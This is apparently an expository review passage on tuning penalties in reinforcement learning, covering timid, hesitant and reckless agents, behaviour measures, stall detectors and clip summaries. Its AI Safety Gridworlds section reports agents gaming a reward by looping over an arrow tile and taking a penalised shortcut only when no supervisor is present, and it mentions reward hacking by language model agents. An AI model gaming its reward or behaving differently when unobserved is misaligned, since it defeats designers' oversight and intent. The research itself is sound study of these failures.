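Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 cut collisions with the training pillars from 6.5 to 1.0 percent of episodes. Subtracting the collisions and arrivals shows that the share of episodes in which the arm did neither rose from about 1 percent to about 9 percent. A designer who looked only at collisions would have missed this increase. It is weak evidence of timidity, though, because just one of the ten agents never reaching the goal would be enough to cause it. The larger penalties also did little to make the arm keep its distance. The arm incurs no contact penalty whether it passes 1 millimetre or 50 millimetres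 from the pillar, so the penalty gives it no direct reason to leave more room.

Hao also varied a penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar. At its usual weight, ten agents left an average gap of 46.5 millimetres and arrived safely in 95.2 percent of episodes. Doubling the weight widened the gap to 67.8 millimetres but cut safe arrivals to 55.6 percent. Three of the ten agents had hardly learned to reach the goal, while the other seven must have averaged between 76 and 79 percent. A designer who trained only one agent would probably have got one of the seven and not seen that training could fail this way.

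The rule for ending episodes also made a large difference. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and agents without the proximity penalty eventually collided in every episode. Hao treats this as a failure to learn. The agents may have collided because the arm lost points at every step and a collision stopped the losses, as it did for the car 40 steps from its goal.

### The crowd that stood still

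An earlier sweep shows how misleading a single measure can be. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated pedestrians to walk to their destinations without bumping into one another. In the standard set-up, each pedestrian earned 10 points for arriving and 1 for each metre of progress. It lost 0.005 points per step, and more if its speed differed from a comfortable 1.33 metres per second. It also lost points for each step it spent in a collision.

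In the first sweep, 12 pedestrians started at points around a circle and tried to walk to the opposite side. They arrived reliably when the collision penalty was about 0.05, and less reliably when it was much larger or smaller. Removing the penalty in the hope that pedestrians would learn to avoid collisions for their own convenience did not work as well.

The second sweep put 50 pedestrians in two crossing corridors and raised the collision penalty as high as 20, at which point the penalty for a single step in a collision was twice the reward for arriving. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured success, collisions and energy use. They chose energy because it did not depend on the reward function, and because people avoiding collisions tend to take the path that uses the least energy. Up to a penalty of 1, collisions and energy use changed much as they expected. At 20, the success rate fell,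 as expected, but energy use was the lowest in the sweep because most of the pedestrians were standing still.

This follows from the energy formula, in which a person moving at v metres per second uses 2.23 + 1.26v² joules per second for each kilogram of body weight. Standing still uses 2.23, and walking at 1.33 metres per second uses 4.46, twice as much. A pedestrian who stands still until time runs out therefore uses less energy than one who walks to the goal if the time limit is less than twice the duration of the walk. The corridors were 20 metres long and took about 15 seconds to walk, so standing still used less energy under any limit shorter than about 30 seconds. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also blame the short time limit.

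Runs with other design choices often failed in another way, with one group walking efficiently to its destination while the other stayed where it was. Energy use was again very low, and the success rate stuck at 50 percent.

Choosing the penalty by energy use alone would have meant picking the crowd that did not walk. Energy use was independent of the reward function, but it was still misleading because it falls whenever an agent does less. Counts of collisions, jerky movements and broken traffic rules can fall for the same reason. A simple precaution is to include in every comparison an agent that does nothing, and note which measures it scores best on.

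Another approach is to compute such measures only over successful episodes. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies a robot moving among people, reports rates of success, collision and time-out for all episodes, but reports measures of people's comfort only for episodes in which the robot reached its goal. A robot that avoids people by standing in a corner therefore gets no credit for their comfort. A robot that completes only the easy trips could still score well on comfort, so readers also need the success rate.

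### Sweeps without a good value

A sweep may also show that no penalty gives the behaviour the designer wants. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, describes sweeps on three tasks in SafeLife. SafeLife is a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by fixed rules. The agent gets a penalty, weighted by λ, for side effects, meaning damage to patterns that its task does not require it to touch.

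In the first task, the agent had to fill marked squares with new living cells, with many other patterns in the way. Weights & Biases scored each agent by

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length / 1000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps the agent took. An agent that did nothing for 1,000 steps would score 0. One that completed the whole task in 500 steps would earn 87.5 points, but side effects of 0.44 would cancel them. Agents in the sweep managed either a moderately high reward or few side effects, never both, and all of them scored below zero. By this score, a penalty large enough to make the agent idle would have been an improvement.

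The second task, removing patterns, was easier, and the scores were mostly positive. Below a λ of about 0.35, the size of the penalty made little difference. Above that, the agents' performance dropped quickly, and at slightly higher values the side effects fell to almost nothing because the agents had stopped doing the task.

Some abruptness is expected, since most chances to remove a pattern may have about the same break-even penalty. But an agent that always found the best policy would switch directly from working to abstaining, whereas here safety improved only after performance had dropped. For some values of λ, the agents therefore did their task badly and still caused damage. This suggests that the larger penalties also interfered with learning, though the sweep cannot confirm it.

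The third task was to walk to an exit. Each level had a region of fragile green patterns, which usually broke when the agent walked through or beside them, and a region of yellow patterns that soon recovered from small disturbances. A careful agent would take the yellow route. Weights & Biases varied λ and the discount factor, but the discount factor had little effect. Larger penalties tended to reduce the damage, but it remained substantial. The agents did not reliably learn to prefer the yellow region at any penalty size, and raising the penalty does not help an agent that has not learned which patterns break.

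If a sweep contains usable values, one well inside the usable range is safer than one at its edge. On the pattern-removal task, an agent trained with λ at 0.34 might do as well as one trained at 0.1, but a slightly harder set of levels could push the first agent over the threshold.

### When a strong penalty does no harm

*On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Carmel and Katz, 2023) reports a case where a strong penalty worked almost perfectly. The agent played Snake, in which a snake grows by eating apples and dies if it hits a wall or its own tail. The rewards were 10 for eating an apple, 1 for moving closer to it, −1 for moving away and −100 for dying. The trained agent was sometimes hesitant, turning aside on its way to an apple although no obstacle was near.

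Carmel and Katz collected about 3,500 examples of this move and 18,000 acceptable ones, and used them to train a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of simple questions. They then retrained the agent. Whenever the tree recognised the bad move, they multiplied the reward by a number α between 0 and 1 if it was positive, and divided it by α if it was negative. With α = 0.1, the usual −1 for moving away from the apple became −10.

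Carmel and Katz tested α at 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, training four agents at each value and having every agent play 100 games. The unwanted turns became about 93 percent less frequent, and the average reward fell by about 1.5 percent. They attribute the small loss to penalising too harshly, but with only four agents per value, it could also be chance.

They repeated the experiment on two other systems. One was Aurora, a program that decides how fast a computer sends data over a network. Aurora sometimes sent data more slowly when conditions were nearly perfect, and the penalty made this about 60 percent rarer. The other system controlled traffic lights and sometimes gave a green light to empty lanes while cars queued in others. The penalty made this 89.4 percent rarer. The average reward went up in both systems.

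So a strong penalty does not always make an agent timid, and it can even cure hesitation. The most important difference between the snake and the pedestrian in the crowd is what each has to give up. A snake that stops turning aside loses nothing, because carrying on towards the apple was already better under the original rewards. A pedestrian can be certain of avoiding collisions only by staying out of the crossing, so it cannot reach its destination. Hao's arm was more like the snake, since it could go round the pillars and still reach its goal.

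*Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty in a task where a robot had to press a button, which requires contact. Agents trained with an existing method called Domino never touched the button, and their returns were near zero. When the researchers added an initial training stage that brought the agents close to a good solution, every policy solved the task under the same penalties, so the Domino agents' timidity was a learning failure.

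The agent must also be able to tell when the penalty applies. Snake's input has 12 yes-or-no values that give the direction of the apple, the snake's heading and any obstacles next to its head. From these and the chosen move, the decision tree could identify the bad turns with 99.92 percent accuracy, so the agent had the information it needed to avoid only those turns. The SafeLife agents had to learn from experience which patterns were fragile, but did not.

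The penalties also differed in size. The largest in Snake was ten times the original, but only as large as the reward for one apple. The largest in the crowd was 400 times the one that worked best. Carmel and Katz warn that lowering α too far may interfere with training, and their experiment doesn't show what a penalty of 1,000 for a wrong turn would have done.

### What developers report

Many projects adjust a penalty by trial and error and describe the process in a sentence or two. These reports seldom give success rates or the number of random seeds, so they show the direction of an effect better than its size.

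Mukherji, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Annotated Temporal (LAT) Logic for Non-Markovian Reasoning*, trained agents for a war game on a grid with mountains. A team won by reaching the enemy's base or shooting all the enemy's agents. At first, the penalty for being shot was 400 points, and the agents learned to hide behind the mountains and made little attempt to win. Halving the penalty to 200 gave a more balanced policy.

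In the final version, shooting an opponent earned 400 points, and winning or losing the game was worth 250 either way. If those rewards were the same at the start, an exchange of fire with even odds averaged zero points under the first penalty and 0.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 200 = 100 points under the second.

Mukherji and colleagues also penalised agents in the same game for trying to fire with no bullets left. When this penalty was high, the agents stopped shooting altogether, so the researchers reduced it to 10. The agents probably stopped because their input did not include their own remaining ammunition, only the positions of both agents, the number of enemy bullets in the air and the position of the nearest one. Since an agent could not tell whether its gun was loaded, it could avoid the penalty only by firing less. Adding the agent's own bullet count to the input might have made the higher penalty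 harmless, though the researchers do not report trying this.

In *Imagined Potential Games*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) had trouble with penalties that were too large and too small. Their agent had to pass other agents in a hallway wide enough for only one. It earned points for progress towards its goal and lost points for the energy it used to accelerate and turn. When a step forward lost more points than it earned, the agent stayed where it was. When the collision penalty was too high, the agent kept so far from the walls that it never entered the narrow hallway. When the penalty was too low, it crashed on purpose to stop losing points. Agents lost especially many points by backing up to let another agent pass, so those that most needed to be patient had the most to gain from crashing.

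Changing the collision penalty would not have solved all of these problems. Sun and colleagues also guaranteed the agent a reward of at least 0.01 for every step it survived, which removed the reason to crash. If every value in a sweep fails, the next thing to examine is the reward or other penalty that the swept penalty is weighed against.

*Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in choosing, by experiment, how heavily to penalise obstacles in the safety zones around the dog and its handler. Smaller penalties gave "more aggressive and dangerous" policies, and larger ones gave "skittish" policies. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, combines a collision penalty of 6 with a penalty of 0.05 for each step at less than 1 metre per second, so that cars do not learn to stop and wait. Ignoring discounting, 120 steps of idling incur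 the same total penalty as one collision. The paper reports that settling on such values took extensive iteration.

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes a skating game in which a team of agents received a penalty whenever its opponents earned a reward. When the penalty was as large as the opponents' reward, the agents defended cautiously and never tried for goals worth several points. When it was half that size, they attacked and defended well. With no penalty, they quickly learned to score the more valuable goals but took longer to learn to defend. The developers used different settings to produce opponents of different difficulty.

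These results depended on the developers blocking actions that were impossible at a given moment. Before they did this, training with penalties was unstable and ended with agents that did nothing, so a sweep run then would have made every penalty look too large.

### Training one agent for the whole range

Training across a range of penalties takes a lot of computing time. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), training one driving policy took 8 to 10 days on a data-centre graphics processor. Testing six penalty values with five seeds each would have taken at least 240 days on the same processor.

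They trained a single policy for a range of penalties instead. Each simulated driver gets a random collision weight C between 0 and 1, and the policy receives C as an input. A driver that collides at v metres per second loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points, and it earns 0.25 points for reaching the next waypoint on its route. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 1 loses as much in a collision as it earns from eight waypoints, while a driver with C = 0 loses nothing. The same network learns to drive in both ways, and its designer can choose a value of C later without retraining it.

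This is less controlled than a sweep. The drivers also get random weights for leaving the road, running red lights and several other things. They share the road with drivers of every temperament, so a cautious driver may behave differently than it would if all the others were cautious too. A collision ends a driver's run only if C is at least 0.5, so drivers on either side of that value differ in more than the size of their penalty. A designer who found a sudden change in behaviour near 0.5 would need separate training runs to find out which difference caused it.

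Sisask and colleagues set every penalty weight to the highest value used in training for their tests in the CARLA simulator, but the cars still ran red lights. In about 16 percent of the 110 violations the researchers inspected, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line. The reward function penalised only crossing the line, which covered only the car's own side of the road, so a larger penalty would have given the car no reason to stop in these cases.

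## Measuring avoidance, hesitation and risk-taking

Suppose a designer runs two trained agents for 100 episodes each. The rewards are 10 for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision and 0 for running out of time. The first agent reaches the goal 60 times and times out 40 times. The second reaches the goal 80 times, collides 10 times and times out 10 times. Their average returns are:

First agent: (60 × 10) / 100 = 6.0

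Second agent: (80 × 10 − 10 × 20) / 100 = 6.0

The first agent looks timid and the second looks reckless, but average return does not distinguish them. Two extra goals make up for one collision, so 62 goals with one collision also average 6.0, as do other combinations at the same rate, up to 86 goals with 13 collisions.

Average returns are also hard to compare across a penalty sweep, because each agent's return includes a different penalty. The second agent's same 100 episodes would average 7.0 with a collision penalty of 10 and 4.0 with a penalty of 40.

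The simplest remedy is to report goals, collisions and time-outs separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) adds finer measures for robots that move among people, including stalled time, the smallest distance to a person and the smallest time to collision. Time to collision is how long the robot and a person would take to collide if both kept moving in a straight line. If they are 3 metres apart and each approaches the other at 1 metre per second, it is 1.5 seconds.

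Near misses are useful because collisions are usually rare. Ten collisions in 100 episodes are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 percent. Near misses happen more often, so the same number of episodes gives a firmer estimate.

Outcome counts don't show how the agent behaved. Forty time-outs could come from an agent that never left the start, one that went back and forth, or one that was slow. The counts also depend on the environment, since a reckless driver may have no collisions on an empty road.

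### Behaviour measures

Rachum and colleagues propose measuring the behaviour on the policy itself. They define a behaviour measure as any function from policies to numbers,

m : Π → ℝ

where Π is the set of possible policies and a larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, where researchers use similar functions to search for solutions that behave differently from one another.

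The definition has to fit four properties, which Rachum and colleagues draw from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's account of behaviour as a tendency to act in certain ways in certain situations:

- **Action-based.** A behaviour consists of actions the agent tends to choose. A crash is a consequence, while speeding up behind another car is a behaviour.
- **Recurring.** It appears in many episodes. If a music service plays *The Final Countdown* for 10 percent of all requests, no single choice of the song needs explaining, but the pattern does.
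- **Graded.** A policy can show it weakly, strongly or anywhere in between.
- **Scoped.** It concerns only some situations and some actions. To find out whether a warehouse robot rushes at people, only the moments when it is heading towards someone matter.

To compute a measure, the designer feeds the policy each observation (the agent's input at one time step) from a fixed set and averages the probability of the action in question. For tailgating, the car is close behind another in every observation, and the measure is the average probability of not slowing down. If a policy slows down with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such observations, its tailgating score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4.

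Because the observations are fixed, every policy faces the same situations. The designer does not have to run new episodes, and the score does not vary by chance between sets of episodes. The designer can also calculate how a small change to any of the network's weights would change the score, which some methods for explaining behaviour require.

Rachum and colleagues demonstrate this on the simulated car that went from cautious to risky driving during training. The car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on. From recorded drives, they picked six observations in which the car moved left, moved right or sped up and crashed two time steps later, with two observations for each action. Their collision measure is the average probability that the policy chooses the action that led to the crash:

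m = (1/6) × Σ π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability of action aᵢ given observation oᵢ. They tracked this probability through training as a proof of concept. The test covers only six hand-picked situations, so a car could learn to avoid all six mistakes and still crash elsewhere.

### One measure for each behaviour

The corridor robot can illustrate all four behaviours. Suppose the stairwell now has a gate in front of it, and the robot can see whether the gate is open. When the gate is closed, there is no risk of a fall. The designer accepts the 10 percent risk when there is no other way through, but not when the side passage is available. The door that needs two robots is in a separate corridor without stairs.

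| Behaviour | Fixed observations | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Timid | Square 3, with the gate closed and with it open | P(forward if closed) − P(forward if open) |
| Hesitant | Squares 1, 2 and 3, with the gate open | Chance that a robot on square 2 is there again two steps later |
| Aloof | Square 5, with another robot ready at the door | 1 − P(forward) |
| Reckless | Entrance to the side passage, with the gate open | P(direct route) |

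The hesitation measure adds up the three ways to return to square 2, which are waiting twice, going forward and back, and going back and forward:

P(wait on 2)² + P(forward on 2) × P(back on 3) + P(back on 2) × P(forward on 1)

A robot that always goes forward scores 0 for both timidity and hesitation. One that waits whenever the gate is open, and otherwise goes forward, scores 1 for both, since the two behaviours overlap. A robot that goes back and forth between squares 2 and 3 scores 1 for hesitation but 0 for timidity, because it does this whether or not the gate is open. A count of time-outs would not show that the gate has no effect on this robot.

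The scores need a baseline because even an untrained robot that picks among its three actions at random scores one third for hesitation and two thirds for aloofness.

Single-step probabilities can also make a robot that is only slow look like one that gives up the task. Suppose a robot on square 3 always goes forward if the gate is closed. If the gate is open, it goes forward with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits. Its timidity score is 0.9, but in a 50-step episode it has about 46 chances to set off in time to deliver the parcel, so it does so in more than 99 percent of episodes.

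Choosing the observations is the hardest part, as Rachum and colleagues acknowledge. One driver may pull out to overtake at 20 metres and another at 10, so a measure taken only at 20 metres would record the second driver as hardly ever overtaking. Many behaviours also take several actions in sequence. A policy's choices in situations it never reaches may be arbitrary. If the corridor robot stopped leaving square 1 long ago, its action on square 3 may be left over from early in training.

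The alternative is to measure behaviour along the agent's own runs. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with the same formula as the expected return, replacing the reward with a signal for the behaviour:

b = E[Σ γᵗ m(sₜ, aₜ)]

The signal m(sₜ, aₜ) could be 1 for every step on which the robot stands still and 0 otherwise. A measure like this covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a robot that never goes near the stairs would score zero for risk-taking, whatever it would do there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, standing still on step 20 counts for only 12 percent as much as standing still at the start. Hesitation often comes late in an episode, so an undiscounted count is probably better for measuring it.

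A designer needs the fixed observations to learn how an agent would act beside a hazard, and the runs to learn how often it takes that risk in use.

### Howard's catalogue of hesitation

The hesitation measure above detects only a return to the same square within two steps. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, catalogues 14 ways in which a robot navigating a grid can get stuck or waste effort, and gives each a detection rule. The robot has a planner, a program that repeatedly computes the cheapest route to the goal. Five of the patterns are forms of hesitation:

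| Pattern | What the robot does | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Alternates between two first steps although nothing has changed | High alternation rate between routes of almost equal cost |
| Perseveration loop | Cycles between two or three squares | Short repeating cycle of positions, with little progress |
| Paralysis | Keeps planning but does not take the first step | Many rounds of planning, no movement and no new information |
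| Hypervigilance | Keeps stopping to compare similar options again | High ratio of planning to movement, with frequent near ties |
| Exploration paralysis | Stays in the mapped area although the goal is outside it | Almost no steps into unmapped squares while the need to explore grows |

A very simple rule can produce a perseveration loop. In one of Howard's examples, a robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. Square A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves from A to B, the square with 0.3. B's other neighbours both have a value of 0.4, so the robot returns to A and repeats the cycle for ever. The agent on the island in Mani and colleagues' experiment moved between a few cells in much the same way.

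Most of the detectors also use progress per step, the average reduction in distance to the goal over the last H steps:

progress = (1/H) × Σ (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) = (d₀ − d_H) / H

The distances in between cancel out, so only the first and last matter. A robot that goes straight to its goal scores 1, and one that goes back and forth scores about 0.

Low progress alone is weak evidence of hesitation. In the textbook grid with two exits, the best policy at a step reward of −0.04 takes the longer route to the good exit from the third square of the bottom row. If every move succeeds, the agent's distance from that exit goes from 3 to 4, 5, 4 and back to 3, so a detector that measures net progress over four steps would flag the best policy as stuck. A seven-step window would show the agent reaching the exit. Requiring repeated positions as well as low progress would also prevent the false alarm, because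 the agent never visits the same square twice.

Repeated positions can also be mistaken for hesitation. Howard describes a drive in the Czech Republic on which a satellite navigation system kept routing the driver back to a closed motorway. The car went round the same loop, although the driver was not hesitating.

Much of the catalogue concerns planners. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually maps each observation directly to an action without comparing routes, so it has no planning rounds to count and no near ties between routes to detect. The signals based on movement still apply. Howard's list of metrics includes the number of changes of heading per 20 steps, the percentage by which a path is longer than the lowest-risk plan, and "freeze ticks", which are steps without movement while a safe action exists. Requiring a safe action excludes cases where people have boxed the robot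 in.

Howard illustrates the patterns with small constructed grids, but ran simulations only of lasting avoidance. Howard leaves most thresholds in the detection rules as symbols and does not report how often the rules are right. The rules are best used as a checklist of things to look for.

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested detectors for robot policies learned by imitating people rather than from rewards. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy then predicts a new sequence that partly overlaps the old one in time. One detector measures how much consecutive predictions differ where they overlap and adds up the differences over the episode. A policy that kept switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right would have a high total.

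The first detector, which catches erratic movement, may give a stalled robot a low total, because a policy that keeps predicting no movement is consistent. Agia and colleagues therefore added a second detector, a model that interprets images and text. It gets a video of the robot, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. The two detectors together caught over 97 percent of failures, 18 percent more than either caught alone.

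### A score hidden from the agent

Behaviour measures show what an agent does, but not whether the result is good overall. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its test environments two functions. The agent learns from the reward function. The performance function, which the agent never sees, scores how well it did what the designer wanted, including doing it safely.

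If the two functions differ, Leike and colleagues call the task a specification problem. If they are the same and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a change to the environment after training, they call it a robustness problem. This is close to the distinction between a misspecified reward and a learning failure, though robustness problems also include cases where the agent learned its training environment well.

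One of the specification problems is a small version of CoastRunners. A boat should go clockwise round a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. It can earn just as much by moving back and forth over a single arrow. The performance function counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement, so going back and forth scores about zero. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to go back and forth. Training would have looked successful if judged only by the return.

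In another environment, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The performance function subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, so their average return was 15 points higher than their average performance.

The performance function does not treat inaction as safe by default. In a third environment, the agent has to get past a box without pushing it into a position that cannot be reversed. It gets −1 per step and 50 for reaching the goal, and the performance function subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner. An agent that pushed the box into a corner and reached the goal in 20 steps would score 50 − 20 − 10 = 20, while one that bumped against a wall for 100 steps would score −100. Leike and colleagues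 accept this ranking because they want the performance function to represent everything the designer cares about, including the task.

A hidden score can distinguish between the two agents described at the start of this section, but which one scores higher depends on the designer's priorities. If a collision should lose 100 points, the first agent still averages 6.0 and the second drops to −2.0. If a collision should lose 20 points after all, but every time-out should lose 10, the first agent averages 2.0 and the second 5.0.

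A correct average score can combine opposite behaviours. In a robustness problem, Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one cell. After the move, the average return was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. The agents' failures included running straight at the lava and bumping into the same wall for a whole episode, and these two problems need different fixes.

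Scores for the finished agent also omit what happened during training. Both algorithms learned to cross an island to a goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. For a real robot that breaks when wet, that count would matter more than the final score. Leike and colleagues also left out the worst quarter of the training runs to reduce noise in their results. Someone looking for timid agents should keep those runs, since they may be the ones in which the agent stopped trying.

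Training on the hidden score is risky because designers usually can't write it down completely outside a test environment. They may have only people's judgements of a few runs, or a rough formula with gaps. If they trained on it, the agent could learn to exploit those gaps, and the score would no longer be an independent check. Even a score kept out of training can be a poor one, as with the simulated pedestrians who used the least energy by standing still.

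Leike and colleagues wrote each performance function for one environment and do not expect it to generalize to others. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in text versions of these environments and also keeps the two scores separate.

### Where thresholds come from

A designer using any of these measures has to decide which values count as a problem. The easiest way is to choose a limit by hand. *FLUX* (2026), a study of robot navigation, counts a robot as stuck if it moves less than 0.1 metres in more than 2 seconds, and then ends the episode. This rule is easy to apply and repeat, but it would also count a robot as stuck if it stopped for 3 seconds to let someone pass.

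Agia and colleagues instead set the threshold from successful runs. They compute the total inconsistency of each run and set the threshold so that only a small share of the totals exceed it. With 50 successful runs and a limit of 10 percent on false alarms, the threshold is roughly the fifth-highest total. If new successful runs come from the same conditions, the chance of flagging one by mistake is at most 10 percent. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses the same kind of guarantee.

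The guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector misses. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. A detector that flags every run at the start catches every failure without delay, but its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

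Successful runs can also be a poor standard for hesitation. If an agent dithers on every trip but usually arrives, a threshold based on its successful runs would classify dithering as normal. Runs by a more capable agent or a human operator would give a stricter threshold.

However, successful runs can help with detours. *Reflex* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) speeds up robots by reusing stored actions, but small errors sometimes build up and cause a robot to stall. The system matches recent observations to successful episodes to estimate how far the task has progressed. If the robot falls behind, the system returns to computing actions with the full policy. On the textbook grid, this comparison would not flag the agent that went the long way round, because other successful runs would have taken the same route.

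### When waiting is the right action

No fixed limit on standing still can be right everywhere, because the best length of wait depends on what the agent is waiting for. Suppose a person blocks a robot's route, and a detour would take an extra 60 seconds. There is a 90 percent chance that the person will move after 5 seconds, and otherwise the person will stay for 300 seconds. The expected delays are:

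- **Detour at once:** 60 seconds
- **Wait 5 seconds, then take the detour if necessary:** 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 60) = 11 seconds
- **Wait until the person moves:** 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 34.5 seconds

The robot should wait for 5 seconds and then leave, so only standing still beyond 5 seconds counts as hesitation. If the obstacle is a chair with a 5 percent chance of moving after 5 seconds, waiting gives an expected delay of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 65 = 62 seconds. The detour takes 60 seconds, so the robot should take it at once.

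Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, built a route planner that makes this calculation. It learns from experience how long people, chairs, bins and tubes tend to stay in the way, and computes how long to wait for each before going round. They compared it with simpler rules in a simulation, averaging the results over 100 runs of 1,000 trips:

| Rule | Time to goal | Time spent waiting | Route changes per trip |
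|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 218.2 s | 186.2 s | 0 |
| Always take another route | 264.7 s | 0 s | 24.2 |
| Wait for people only | 210.5 s | 29.0 s | 11.9 |
| Learned waiting times | 160.7 s | 121.9 s | 0.5 |

The planner with learned waiting times was the fastest of the four and came within 1 percent of a version that knew the true distribution of clearance times. It spent about three quarters of the average trip standing still. Measured by stalled time, it would have ranked as more hesitant than two slower rules, including one that never waited. It waited about 36 seconds per blockage on average, so the 2-second limit in *FLUX* would have ended many of its trips early.

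Waiting can also be part of the task. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) rewards its robot for stopping when a person is close, and adds a Yielding Score to measure how well it does so. A robot that scores well will have more stalled time than one that keeps moving.

A better measure of hesitation would therefore count only the time an agent waits after it should have acted. To find when it should have acted, the designer needs to estimate how long obstacles usually last, and that estimate must include cases where the robot left before the obstacle cleared. In a test where obstacles lasted either 5 or 250 seconds, Sahak and colleagues found that leaving those cases out lowered the estimated remaining time from 241.4 to 205.8 seconds, when the true figure was 246.1. A designer using the lower estimate would excuse some waits that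 were too long.

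## Watching an agent and describing what it does

Designers can only measure a behaviour that someone has thought of, and they usually discover unexpected ones by watching the agent. Whole episodes take a long time to watch and are mostly routine, so researchers have built tools that select a few short clips or display the agent's estimate of future reward for each action. In tests, people who used these tools often misjudged the agents.

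### Clips of important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, describe an algorithm that picks out the moments when the choice of action matters most. It gives each state s an importance:

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's policy. The importance of a state is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values.

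One example is the corridor robot that always goes forward, with a fall penalty of 20 and a discount factor of 0.9. On square 1, going forward is worth 4.3 and waiting a step is worth 3.9, so the importance is 0.4. On square 5, going forward is worth 10, but going back onto the stairwell square is worth only 5.3, so the importance is 4.7, the highest in the corridor. The robot has already passed the stairs by then, so a single frame would not show the danger.

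HIGHLIGHTS shows the steps around each important state. In Amir and Amir's experiment, a summary had five clips of 40 steps each, drawn from 50 simulated games of Pacman. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two, so that the five clips don't all show nearly the same escape.

Participants watched summaries of Pacman agents that differed in skill and chose one to play on their behalf. They picked the better agent more often after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips or the start of the agent's play. A variant of HIGHLIGHTS improved their choices further. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a study of written summaries.

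HIGHLIGHTS is less suited to finding hesitation. An agent may hesitate because it estimates about the same return for every action, and such states have an importance near zero. Importance also depends on the agent's estimates, so if the agent underestimates a hazard, the summary may leave it out.

### Clips chosen by the agent's experience

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select clips using statistics from the agent's training and later play. They look for states that the agent visits very often or very rarely, and for states that it values more, or less, than any state that can follow. They also look for states where its choice of action varies a lot or hardly at all, which they measure as

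evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

where p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent chose action a, and N is the number of actions. The result is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it does everything equally often. With four actions, an agent that goes forward on half its visits to a state and back on the other half scores 0.5. But a robot that always goes forward from square 2 and always back from square 3 scores 0 on both squares, although it is getting nowhere.

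Sequeira and Gervasio tested the clips with the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and jumps across a river on floating logs to reach a lilypad. Reaching a lilypad earned 5,000 points, and losing a life normally took away 200. The "optimized" agent could see cars at a moderate distance, and the "high-vision" agent could see them from much further away. The "fear-water" agent could see as far as the optimized one but lost 10,000 points for dying in the river. It started training with all its estimated returns at 0 instead of 5,000, which gave it less reason to explore.

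After training, each agent played 2,000 games with three lives per game:

| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 kinds of summary, with the three agents shown side by side. The participants believed the agents were human players. They said where each one spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was overall.

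No kind of summary gave an accurate picture of all three agents. Clips showing only low-valued states made the optimized agent look worse than it was, while clips showing only high-valued states misled viewers about the high-vision agent. A mixture of frequent and rare states worked fairly well. Summaries with one clip of every kind did poorly, and viewers were least confident about them.

Viewers thought the fear-water agent needed practice about equally everywhere, although its main problem was getting onto the logs. Some of their apparent error came from the scoring. Sequeira and Gervasio judged the answers against the number of deaths in each region, and this agent never died in the river because it stayed out. Viewers who sensibly answered "the river" therefore lowered the group's accuracy score.

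### Asking for particular clips

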